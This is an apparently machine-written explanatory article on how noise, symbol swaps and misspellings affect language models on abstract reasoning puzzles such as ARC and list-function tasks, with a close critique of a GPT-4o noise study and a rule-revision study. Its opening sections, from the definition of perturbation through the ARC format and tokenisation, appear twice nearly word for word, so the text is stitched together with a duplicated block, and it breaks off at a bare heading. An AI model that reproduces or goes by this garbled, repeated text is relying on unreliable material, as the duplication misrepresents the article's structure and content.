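# How noise and small input changes affect language models on abstract reasoning tasks

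## What is an abstract reasoning task, and what does it mean to perturb one?

An abstract reasoning task is a puzzle in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Psychologists have long used these puzzles in intelligence tests because they require little prior knowledge. Researchers now also give them to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

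A model can solve a puzzle by finding the rule, or it can get the right answer without representing the rule at all, by relying on surface statistics, which are regularities in how pieces of text occur together. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out which of these models do by deliberately changing the puzzles and measuring how far accuracy falls. These changes, called perturbations, include putting wrong values into the examples, swapping the symbols, adding irrelevant details and misspelling the instructions. What a fall in accuracy means depends a good deal on how the perturbation changed the puzzle.

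### A small puzzle in the ARC format

The best-known tasks come from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and two harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, have followed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two. Each puzzle has at least two demonstrations (the median is three), each pairing an input grid with the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The solver must then build the output for one or more test inputs, with two attempts at each. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell holds one of ten values. People usually see these values as colours, while language models usually get them as the digits 0 to 9.

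Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones:

```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Demonstration 3      Test input

1 0 0    0 0 1       0 4 4    4 4 0       0 0 8    8 0 0       6 0 0    ? ? ?
2 0 0 -> 0 0 2       0 0 4 -> 4 0 0       0 8 0 -> 0 8 0       6 6 0 -> ? ? ?
0 3 0    0 3 0       5 0 0    0 0 5       8 8 0    0 8 8       0 0 7    ? ? ?
```

The rule is to reverse every row, so the answer has the rows 0 0 6, 0 6 6 and 7 0 0. A solver must find the rule from the demonstrations (rule induction) and apply it to the test input (rule application), and it can fail at either step.

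Every ARC puzzle has its own rule. The designers assume only what they call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic topology, which children typically have before age four. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. Less select groups do worse. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the field by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which the average online worker solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and puts the average individual score on ARC-AGI-2 at 60%.

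A language model that works from text has no picture of the grid. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, short chunks such as a digit, a comma or a common word, and the model processes these as one long sequence. An experimenter therefore has to write each grid out as a line. Khandalkar, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Noise on LLM-Models Performance in Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)*, who added random noise to ARC grids, treat a grid as a list of lists of integers. In that notation the test input above becomes:

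```
[[6,0,0],[6,6,0],[0,0,7]]
```

If each digit, comma and bracket is its own token, nine cells become 25 tokens. Many tokenisers merge some of the punctuation, so the count varies. Cells that are side by side in the grid stay close together in the text, but a cell and the one beneath it are a full row apart. That is three digits here and thirty in the widest grids, where a vertical stripe becomes every thirtieth digit. A puzzle with three demonstrations and one test input, with every grid at full size, has 6,300 digits before counting punctuation.

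Three other kinds of puzzle appear in the same literature. In a list function task, the solver sees lists of numbers paired with their transformed versions and must find the operation, such as sorting, reversing or filtering. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 250 such tasks that originated in cognitive science. In a letter-string analogy, the solver is told that abc becomes abd and must decide what ijk should become; most people answer ijl. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a 1938 test that Chollet partly modelled ARC on, the solver sees a matrix of figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern.

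### Four things a perturbation can do to the puzzle

The useful question about any perturbation is whether it leaves the right answer fixed, meaning that the simplest rule that fits every demonstration still gives one definite output. Ordinary puzzle-solving takes this standard for granted. It is weaker than requiring the demonstrations to determine a single rule, which three demonstrations never do. For example, "reverse every row unless the grid contains a 7" fits the puzzle above just as well as "reverse every row", but gives a different answer.

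## What is an abstract reasoning task, and what does it mean to perturb one?

An abstract reasoning task is a puzzle in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and then applies it to a new case. Psychologists have long used these puzzles in intelligence tests because they require little prior knowledge. Researchers now also give them to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

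A model that solves a puzzle may have found the rule, or it may have reached the right answer without representing the rule, by relying on surface statistics (regularities in how pieces of text occur together). Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out which by changing the puzzles and measuring how far accuracy falls. They put wrong values into the examples, swap the symbols, add irrelevant details or misspell the instructions. Any deliberate change of this sort is a perturbation. How to interpret a drop in accuracy depends largely on how the change affected the puzzle.

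### A small puzzle in the ARC format

The best-known tasks come from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and two harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, have followed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle has at least two demonstrations (the median is three), and each demonstration pairs an input grid with the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The solver must then build the output for one or more test inputs, with two attempts at each. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell holds one of ten values. People usually see these values as colours, and language models usually receive them as the digits 0 to 9.

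Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones:

```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Demonstration 3      Test input

1 0 0    0 0 1       0 4 4    4 4 0       0 0 8    8 0 0       6 0 0    ? ? ?
2 0 0 -> 0 0 2       0 0 4 -> 4 0 0       0 8 0 -> 0 8 0       6 6 0 -> ? ? ?
0 3 0    0 3 0       5 0 0    0 0 5       8 8 0    0 8 8       0 0 7    ? ? ?
```

The rule is to reverse every row, so the answer's rows are 0 0 6, 0 6 6 and 7 0 0. A solver must find the rule from the demonstrations (rule induction) and apply it to the test input (rule application), and it can fail at either step.

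Each ARC puzzle has its own rule. The designers assume only what they call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple arithmetic and basic topology, which children typically have before age four. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and together solved all of them. Average scores are lower. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which the average online worker solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and it gives an average individual score of 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

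A language model that works from text has no picture of the grid. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, short chunks such as a digit, a comma or a common word, and the model processes these as one long sequence. An experimenter therefore has to write each grid out as a line. Khandalkar, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Noise on LLM-Models Performance in Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC)*, who added random noise to ARC grids, treat a grid as a list of lists of integers. In that notation the test input above becomes:

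```
[[6,0,0],[6,6,0],[0,0,7]]
```

If each digit, comma and bracket is its own token, nine cells become 25 tokens. Many models combine some of the punctuation into shared tokens, so the exact count varies. Side-by-side cells stay close together in the line, but a cell and the one beneath it are a full row apart. That distance is three digits here and thirty in the widest grids, where a vertical stripe becomes every thirtieth digit. A puzzle with three demonstrations and one test input, all on 30-by-30 grids, contains 6,300 digits, not counting punctuation.

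The same literature uses three other kinds of puzzle. In a list function task, the solver sees lists of numbers paired with their transformed versions and must find the operation, such as sorting, reversing or filtering. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, used 250 such tasks that originated in cognitive science. In a letter-string analogy, the solver might be told that abc becomes abd and asked what ijk should become; the usual answer is ijl. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a 1938 test that Vahdati and colleagues name among the forerunners of ARC, show an array of figures with one missing, and the solver picks the figure that completes the pattern.

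### Four things a perturbation can do to the puzzle

An important property of a perturbation is whether it leaves the right answer fixed. Three demonstrations always fit more than one rule. For example, "reverse every row unless the grid contains a 7" fits the puzzle above just as well as "reverse every row", but gives a different answer. "Fixed" therefore has the weaker meaning that the simplest rule fitting every demonstration still gives one definite output, as people ordinarily assume when solving puzzles.

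Some perturbations corrupt the evidence for the rule, usually through noise injection, which replaces randomly chosen parts of the input with wrong values. If the top-right cell of the first output changes from 1 to 2, reversing the rows still fits demonstrations 2 and 3, but neither it nor any other simple rule fits demonstration 1. The demonstrations no longer determine the answer. A solver can still reach the original answer, but only by assuming that one of the examples contains a mistake, and that assumption gets harder to apply as the number of mistakes grows.

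Noise in the test input changes the question, but the demonstrations still show the rule as clearly as before. If the 7 there becomes a 6, a solver that mirrors the grid perfectly will put a 6 in the bottom-left corner, and an experimenter who kept the old answer key will mark that answer wrong.

Papers also define noise level differently. Khandalkar and colleagues use the share of cells altered in a grid, rounded down to a whole number of cells, so on a nine-cell grid a level of 0.1 changes nothing and a level of 0.2 changes one cell. Li and colleagues use the share of demonstrations that are wrong, so a level of 10% means one bad example among their ten. The single wrong cell in the puzzle above is about 2% of the 54 cells in the demonstrations, but it makes 33% of the demonstrations wrong. "10% noise" results from two papers can't be compared without checking which share each paper used.

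Wrong examples can also all follow the same rival rule instead of being random. In one of their tasks, Li and colleagues had models infer the rule behind sums in base 8, where 27 + 14 = 43. The noisy examples followed the much more familiar rule of decimal addition, where 27 + 14 = 41.

Other perturbations keep the rule and change its symbols, size or layout. If q replaces 0, m replaces 6, t replaces 7, and other letters replace the remaining digits, the test input becomes m q q, m m q, q q t, and the answer is the old answer in the new letters. Rotating every grid in the puzzle by a quarter turn rotates the answer the same way, although the rule is now to flip each grid top to bottom. Changing the size needs more care. "Reverse every row" and "swap the two outer columns" are the same operation on a grid three columns wide, but on four columns the first turns the row 6 7 0 0 into 0 0 7 6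 and the second turns it into 0 7 0 6. Widening only the test input therefore makes the puzzle ambiguous, so an experimenter should widen at least one demonstration too.

Counterfactual tasks are closely related to these. They replace the usual convention in a familiar kind of task with an unfamiliar one, as in a letter-string analogy with a reordered alphabet or the base-8 sums. As long as the prompt or the demonstrations make the new convention clear, the answer is fixed, but it differs from the one the usual convention would give.

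A perturbation can also add irrelevant or uncertain information. A confounding attribute is a feature with random values that have no bearing on the answer. In the small puzzle, every cell might carry a second, random digit, so that 6 becomes 6:4, while the task is still to give the first digits of the output. The answer stays the same, but the solver now has to discover that the second digits are irrelevant, and with only three demonstrations, random digits will sometimes form a pattern by chance. To add uncertainty, the prompt might give a test cell as "6 with probability 0.8, 7 with probability 0.2". The rule then still yields a most probable output, but not a certain one.

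Finally, the experimenter can damage the wording of the prompt and leave the grids alone. "Find the rule that turns each input into its output" might become "Fnid teh rule taht tunrs each inptu into its outptu". Provided the sentence is still legible, the answer is exactly what it was. (A typing error that hits one of the digits is another matter, because then it corrupts the evidence.)

Missing evidence can't explain why a model does worse after a consistent change of symbols or a few misspellings. But noise in the demonstrations can remove necessary evidence, so even an ideal solver might fail some puzzles.

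### Measuring the damage

The standard measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are right in every cell. ARC gives no partial credit. Li and colleagues are about as strict with their rule-finding tasks. The model has to write its rule as a short Python program, and a task counts as solved only if the program gets all ten test examples right.

Khandalkar and colleagues also report the percentage of matching cells:

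$$\text{match percentage} = \frac{\text{matching cells}}{\text{total cells}} \times 100$$

The share of cells that match the answer can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but a model can easily score well on it without finding the rule. In the small puzzle, a grid of all zeros matches five of the answer's nine cells, or 56%. If the rule of a larger puzzle recolours four cells in a 10-by-10 grid, a model that copies the input unchanged scores 96%.

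Researchers compare accuracy with and without the perturbation in two ways. With $A_c$ for accuracy on the clean puzzles and $A_p$ for accuracy on the perturbed ones,

$$\text{absolute drop} = A_c - A_p, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_c - A_p}{A_c}$$

Which of two models is more fragile can depend on whether the drop in accuracy is measured in absolute or relative terms. A model that falls from 90% to 60% loses 30 percentage points, or a third of its original accuracy. A model that falls from 30% to 10% loses only 20 points, but that is two thirds of its original accuracy.

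Both drops share a blind spot, since they compare totals and ignore which puzzles the model solved. Li and colleagues therefore introduced a consistency score, the share of puzzles with the same outcome, solved or unsolved, with and without noise:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[s_i^{\,c} = s_i^{\,n}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of puzzles, $s_i^{\,c}$ is 1 if the model solves puzzle $i$ without noise and 0 if it doesn't, $s_i^{\,n}$ is the same for the noisy version, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ. Take ten puzzles:

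| Puzzle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With noise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is 50% in both rows, so both drops are zero. But six of the ten outcomes flipped, three in each direction, so the consistency score is 40%. Li and colleagues report a milder case, in which accuracy did not change and the consistency score was 70%. When noise was added, 15% of all the puzzles went from solved to unsolved, and another 15% went from unsolved to solved.

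The consistency score can also mislead. A model that solves no puzzles, with or without noise, is perfectly consistent. And because most models choose their words partly at random, the outcome can change between two runs on the same clean puzzle. If a model solves each puzzle on 70% of its runs, two clean runs will agree only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. A low score is evidence that noise affects the model only if two clean runs agree more often than a clean run and a noisy run do.

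### How well models do on clean puzzles

How much accuracy a perturbation can remove depends on how well the model does without it, and on ARC, unperturbed accuracy has risen quickly. By February 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0% of ARC-AGI-1, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved more than 96%. In the *Results* table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and one version of Gemini 4 also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and scored 93.8% and 94.2% respectively on ARC-AGI-2.

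Those are commercial models, most of them running in large data centres. The foundation also holds an annual competition in which prize-winning entries must be open source and run without internet access, so they cannot call a commercial model. In 2025 the best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2026 results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same winning score, which earned Chen the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

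*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the competing systems, which scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The system is built on an open-source language model. Several agents independently write and test small programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

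ARC-AGI-3 gives no demonstrations. The solver enters a turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the mechanics and the goal by acting. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won that track of the competition with 72.56%. Commercial models' scores depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning state between requests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% without the adapter and 100% with it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by almost thirty points with no perturbation of the task, so experiments that measure the effect of noise have to hold the surrounding software constant.

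## What happened when random noise was added to ARC grids?

In April 2025, Khandalkar and colleagues added wrong values to the demonstrations in seven ARC puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve, and counted how often the model still produced the right grid. Without noise, it was right 30 times out of 30 on many of the puzzles. With noise, its score often fell to almost zero, and they concluded that the model relies more on memorised patterns than on rules. But the noise was a hundred times heavier than the paper's text suggests, and the other two models in the study failed even the clean puzzles, so all the evidence about noise comes from GPT-4o.

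### The noise procedure

The procedure works on one grid at a time. If the grid has $T$ cells and the noise level is $n$, a number between 0 and 1, the number of cells to corrupt is

$$c = \lfloor n \times T \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A program picks $c$ different cells at random and gives each one a value that differs from its old value. The new values come only from those already present in the input or output grid, so a puzzle without any 5s never acquires one. Khandalkar and colleagues imposed this restriction to keep the altered grids realistic.

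One of their seven puzzles, number 272f95fa in the ARC collection, makes a good illustration. Its inputs contain only 0s and 8s. Two vertical and two horizontal lines of 8s divide each grid into nine regions, and the output fills the five regions that form a cross: 2 at the top, 4 on the left, 6 in the centre, 3 on the right and 1 at the bottom. Here is a shrunken version with 36 cells per grid and one digit per cell. At a noise level of 0.1, three cells change:

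```
Clean input    Clean output    Noisy input    Noisy output

080080         082280          080380         082280
888888         888888          888888         888188
080080         486683          680080         486683
080080         486683          080080         486083
888888         888888          888808         888888
080080         081180          080080         081184
```

The model received noisy inputs with clean outputs in one condition, and clean inputs with noisy outputs in the other. The paper also mentions corrupting both at once but describes no procedure for it. In this puzzle, noise is easier to spot in the inputs. The input-output pair uses seven values, so any corrupted cell has six possible replacements. If all six are equally likely, five out of six corrupted input cells receive a value that no clean input contains. A stray 4 in an output can be identified only by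 its position, because clean outputs also contain 4s.

The noise changed every demonstration, unless a grid was so small that rounding left it untouched. Li and colleagues measure noise by the share of bad demonstrations, which was therefore already at its maximum at the lowest noise setting.

Khandalkar and colleagues also varied the number of noisy copies, showing the model each demonstration one, three or nine times. Each copy had different random errors, and the clean original was not included. Puzzle 272f95fa has two demonstrations, so nine copies of each gave the model 18 examples. For each demonstration, the nine copies paired different inputs with the same output when the noise was in the inputs, and the same input with different outputs when it was in the outputs. In principle, a solver could filter out the noise by taking the most common value of each cell across the copies.

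The prompts printed in the paper's appendix add no noise to the test input, so a model that worked out the rule despite the noise elsewhere would have faced the same final step as in the original task.

### Puzzles, prompts and temperatures

Khandalkar and colleagues used seven of 400 puzzles, citing computing costs. They included only puzzles that GPT-4o solved in more than half of 30 trials without noise. Three of the seven have two demonstrations and four have three. Two of the seven have the same ARC number except for a suffix, so they appear to be versions of one puzzle.

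The experiments used two prompts. The original prompt is an instruction to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid. The new one adds a note that the input or output grids, depending on the condition, contain random noise, and identifies which examples are copies of each other. The note doesn't give the amount of noise. In the noisy-output condition, it also doesn't specify whether the model's answer should be free of noise, although the scoring requires that.

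They also ran the model at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the software samples the next token from these probabilities unchanged. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so the model gives the same or nearly the same answer every time.

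Each noise level had 24 combinations of settings: two places for the noise, three numbers of copies, two prompts and two temperatures. With 30 trials of each combination, a full set is 720 answers per puzzle per level. For each combination, the researchers recorded how many answers were right in every cell, as well as the mean and standard deviation of the share of matching cells.

### GPT-4o's results

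At temperature 0 and without noise, GPT-4o solved all seven puzzles, in many cases with a perfect 30 out of 30. Accuracy fell sharply, often to near zero, at a noise level that Khandalkar and colleagues describe as minimal. Adding noise to either the inputs or the outputs lowered accuracy.

Mentioning the noise in the prompt helped a little, mainly at temperature 0. On puzzle 272f95fa, it helped at low noise levels, and it helped more when the model saw more copies. At higher noise levels, GPT-4o did about equally badly with either prompt.

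Raising the temperature to 1 made the answers worse, even when the demonstrations were clean. Khandalkar and colleagues infer that randomness disrupts structured reasoning, but it could also disrupt the simpler step of writing out the grid. Suppose a model has inferred the correct rule for a 200-cell answer but writes each cell correctly with a probability of only 99%, independently of the others. It will get the whole grid right on $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of its attempts. At 99.9% per cell, it would succeed on 82%. Exact-match accuracy requires every cell to be right, so a small loss of reliability per cell can greatly lower the score. If noisy demonstrations made the model assign slightly less probability to the correct value of each cell, the number of perfect grids at temperature 1 could therefore fall sharply even if the model had still inferred most of the rule.

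The effect of extra copies is less clear because the paper gives two differing accounts of it. The main text reports that increasing the number of copies from one to three and then nine "did not consistently improve accuracy", and that accuracy declined in several cases. But the caption to the graphs for puzzle 272f95fa lists more examples among the things that improve accuracy, and the captions for the other six puzzles refer back to that analysis.

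The two accounts may describe different prompts. According to the main text, performance declined partly because the original prompt didn't mention noise, while the caption describes the benefit of extra examples mostly in connection with the new prompt. The prompt should matter here because the original asks for a rule that turns each input into its output. When one input appears three times with three different outputs, no such rule exists, so the task is impossible if taken literally. The note about noise removes this contradiction. Noisy inputs don't cause the same problem, since a single rule can turn different inputs into the same output.

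Khandalkar and colleagues suggest another cause for the decline, that the model memorised patterns in the noise. Longer prompts might also lower performance, even if every digit were correct. In puzzle 272f95fa, each of the two grids in the first demonstration has 342 cells, so nine copies of the pair contain 6,156 digits. Testing the model with nine clean copies of each demonstration would show how much of the decline comes from length alone.

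### The noise level was 5%, not 0.05%

According to the paper's text, accuracy collapsed at a noise level of "0.05%". Other passages mention 0.125% and a range of 0% to 0.3%. These figures can't be percentages. Even the largest ARC grid has only 900 cells, and 0.05% of 900 is 0.45, which the formula rounds down to zero, so no cells would have changed.

The noise levels make sense as fractions of the cells in a grid. Khandalkar and colleagues explain that a noise level of 0.2 alters 20% of the cells, and the axes of their graphs include values such as 0.025 and 0.225. In one of the noisy prompts in the appendix, about 17 of the 342 cells in the first output grid are wrong, which matches 5% of 342, rounded down.

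For a grid of that size, the two readings lead to very different amounts of noise:

| Noise level in the text | Wrong cells if it is a percentage | Wrong cells if it is a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 17 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 102 |

GPT-4o failed when each demonstration had one wrong cell in twenty, with no clean demonstration for comparison. This still looks like a modest amount of noise, particularly in a puzzle with large blocks of colour. Quoting the 0.05% figure, which would mean one wrong cell in two thousand, understates the noise by a factor of a hundred and makes the model seem much more fragile than the result shows.

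### Seven puzzles that GPT-4o could already solve

The study used seven ARC puzzles, chosen because GPT-4o had solved them, so the abstract's statement that GPT-4o solves "all ARC tasks at zero noise" refers only to those seven. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 9% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles (about 36 puzzles) and 5% on a semi-private set.

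Some puzzles pass this selection test partly by luck. They are unlikely to be as lucky on a retest, so GPT-4o's accuracy would probably fall somewhat even if the puzzles stayed the same. If trials are independent, a puzzle that GPT-4o solves on only 40% of attempts would still pass the selection test about one time in ten.

This effect is too small to explain the results if the trials were independent. A model with a true success rate of 90% would score 30 out of 30 only about 4% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence of a high success rate. A model with a high success rate would almost never score zero on the retest by chance.

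At temperature 0, the trials are far from independent. The clean prompt is the same every time, and the model gives nearly the same answer, so 30 successes may amount to one success recorded 30 times. The noisy trials may have a similar problem, because it is unclear from the description of the method whether each trial had its own random errors. If all 30 trials used the same noisy prompt, a score of zero could be the result of one unlucky set of errors.

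A useful control would have been a harmless change to the prompt, such as reordering the demonstrations or consistently renaming the colours. If GPT-4o often failed after these changes too, part of the drop under noise would come from choosing the exact prompts on which it had happened to succeed. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the drop the wrong values caused. They very likely caused some of it, since the experimenters report poor results at the higher noise levels with both prompts.

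Seven puzzles, two of which appear to be versions of the same one, are also weak evidence about ARC in general. Noise might interfere more with rules that depend on a single cell than with rules about large regions, but seven puzzles are too few to show how the effect varies by type of rule.

### The two models that solved nothing

The study also included Meta's LLaMA 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Neither model solved any of the seven puzzles when no noise was added. Their accuracy couldn't fall below zero, so their results can't show whether noise hurts performance, despite the abstract's claim that noise degraded performance "across all models".

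Khandalkar and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on language may struggle with the spatial patterns in these puzzles. R1's results elsewhere make this explanation hard to accept. In ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), R1 scored 15.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and GPT-4o scored 5%, the reverse of their ranking in the noise study.

Some of the gap could come from how the puzzles were selected. The experimenters picked puzzles that suited GPT-4o but did not filter them for R1. It would not be surprising for a model that solves 15.8% of puzzles to miss all seven in a random set, which would happen about 30% of the time. But puzzles that GPT-4o solves reliably are probably easier than average. If R1 had a 50% chance of solving each one, it would miss all seven less than 1% of the time.

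A fault in the set-up seems at least as likely. The paper doesn't specify which version of R1 was tested, and DeepSeek released several much smaller models under the same name. R1 also used about 6,000 tokens per puzzle in ARC Prize's test, so a low output limit would have cut it off before it reached an answer. The scoring software found each answer by searching the model's text for grids of numbers. A reasoning model may write out several trial grids before the final one, and a simple search could pick up the wrong one. Any of these faults would produce a row of zeros for reasons unrelated to abstract reasoning.

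### What the fall says about memorisation

Khandalkar and colleagues conclude from the sharp fall in accuracy that GPT-4o "relies heavily on pattern memorization rather than generalizable rule learning". Elsewhere in the paper, they say the same model "effectively extracted and applied transformation rules" on the same clean puzzles. These descriptions can't both fully explain the model's answers to the clean puzzles, and the experiment provides little evidence for choosing between them.

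"Memorisation" could mean that GPT-4o had seen the puzzles in its training data and stored the answers, which is possible because ARC has been public since 2019. But the test input was clean, so a model that remembered the answer could still have recognised the puzzle and given that answer, however noisy the demonstrations were. The fall in performance therefore counts somewhat against this kind of memorisation, although garbled text earlier in the prompt might have interfered with recall. One way to check would be to delete the demonstrations and show the model only the test input. A correct answer would then suggest memorisation, since the model could hardly have inferred the rule.

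The word could also mean that the model matches each puzzle to a familiar type of transformation, without working out a rule, and loses the match when stray values appear. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the idea that GPT-4o looks for a rule and treats the demonstrations as correct. A solver of this kind would fail when every demonstration contains errors, because no simple rule fits any of them exactly and the original prompt doesn't indicate that errors are present.

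Noisy outputs can cause another kind of failure. If every output in the prompt has stray cells, a model might reasonably treat them as part of the pattern and add a few to its own answer. That answer would score zero even if the five coloured regions were right.

The wrong answers could help separate these explanations. An answer with the correct regions and a few stray cells would suggest that the model found the rule but also copied the noise. Regions in the wrong colours would suggest that it didn't find the rule. Khandalkar and colleagues write that the model often tried to learn incorrect rules from the noisy outputs, but they don't break the errors down by type. The average share of matching cells can't replace that breakdown, because a model can score well on it by copying the input.

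GPT-4o's accuracy rose when the prompt mentioned the noise, which suggests that it failed some tasks because it treated the noisy demonstrations as accurate. The rise was modest, so either this was a small part of the problem or GPT-4o couldn't make good use of the warning. A prompt that also gave the noise level and asked for a noise-free answer would have been a fairer test.

The experiment therefore shows only that GPT-4o did not cope with errors in about 5% of the cells of every demonstration, even with a brief warning, on a handful of puzzles it could otherwise solve. The experiment was not designed to test whether this kind of fragility means the model lacks rules.

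The study also doesn't show that people would do better than GPT-4o on noisy puzzles. Khandalkar and colleagues describe human thinking as naturally resilient to small distortions, but they didn't test any people, and the high human scores that Chollet and colleagues report come from puzzles without noise. People might well cope with the noise, because a wrong cell on a coloured grid looks like a speck on a picture. But GPT-4o had to find the same cell in a long run of digits, so a fair comparison would give people and the model the puzzle in the same form.

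### No repetition on later models

Khandalkar and colleagues planned to test more examples and newer models, and to trace how noise spreads through a model's layers. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on later models. The closest studies used different tasks as well as different models. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) included GPT-5.4 but used misspelled text instead of corrupted grids.

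GPT-4o, whose performance collapsed when noise was added, solved at most 9% of ARC-AGI-1's clean evaluation puzzles. The best current models solve more than 98%, so it would be a mistake to assume that they are equally fragile, though no one has shown that they aren't.

A repeat of the experiment would be easier to interpret now. Current models solve nearly every puzzle, so experimenters could add noise to a random sample instead of hand-picking puzzles the model can solve. But they would have to be more careful about memorisation. ARC Prize (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours for the digits in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a good deal of ARC data. The model could know the colours without knowing the answers, but a noise test on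 a current model would be more convincing with puzzles that have never been public.

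## What happens when some of the examples are wrong?

Unlike the ARC experiment, two studies of rule induction corrupted only some of the demonstrations, so a solver can look for a rule that fits most of them and treat the rest as mistakes. Both studies measure noise as the share of demonstrations that are wrong.

Accuracy usually fell, but how much depended heavily on the model, the type of puzzle and the method for finding the rule.

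### Proposing, testing and revising rules

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on 250 list function tasks, each with eight demonstrations and eight hidden test cases. In one demonstration, the list 9, 7, 1, 8, 2, 3 becomes 7, 1, 8, because the rule is to drop the first number and the last two.

The method is modeled on a theory of how people find rules. The model first proposes five rules in plain English. A language model translates each one into a Python program, and the software runs the programs on the eight demonstrations and keeps the rule that gets the most right. If that rule fails on any of them, the software shows the model the failures, with the expected and actual outputs, and prompts it for new rules. This repeats until a rule fits all eight demonstrations, or for at most three rounds. A task counts as solved if the final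 program gets every hidden test case right. With clean demonstrations, GPT-4 solved 61.2% of the tasks this way, compared with 42.4% when it proposed a single rule and never revised it.

To add noise, the experimenters replaced one or two numbers in the outputs of one, two or four demonstrations. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model and method | No noise | 1 of 8 wrong | 2 of 8 wrong | 4 of 8 wrong |
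|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one rule, no revision | 42.4 | 38.8 | 23.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5, full loop | 35.6 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude 2, full loop | 36.0 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

With one bad demonstration, GPT-3.5 lost 56% of its original accuracy and Claude 2 lost 63%, while GPT-4 lost less than 10%. GPT-4 may be more robust, but it was also using a different method. Qiu and colleagues report that when GPT-4 used the full loop, it did substantially worse with even one bad demonstration.

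The loop itself may be part of the problem. If the model finds the true rule straight away, the rule fits seven demonstrations but not the corrupted one, so the software reports that the rule doesn't work and the loop continues. Qiu and colleagues noticed that models tended to respond to such feedback with small patches. In one case, "remove the value 2" became a rule to remove 6 if the list contained it and otherwise to remove 2. A patch like this can make a correct rule fit the corrupted demonstration but fail on the test cases. The software would then select the patched rule because it fits all eight demonstrations. This would explain large losses from a single error, but the experiment didn't test the explanation.

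### People's rules also got worse

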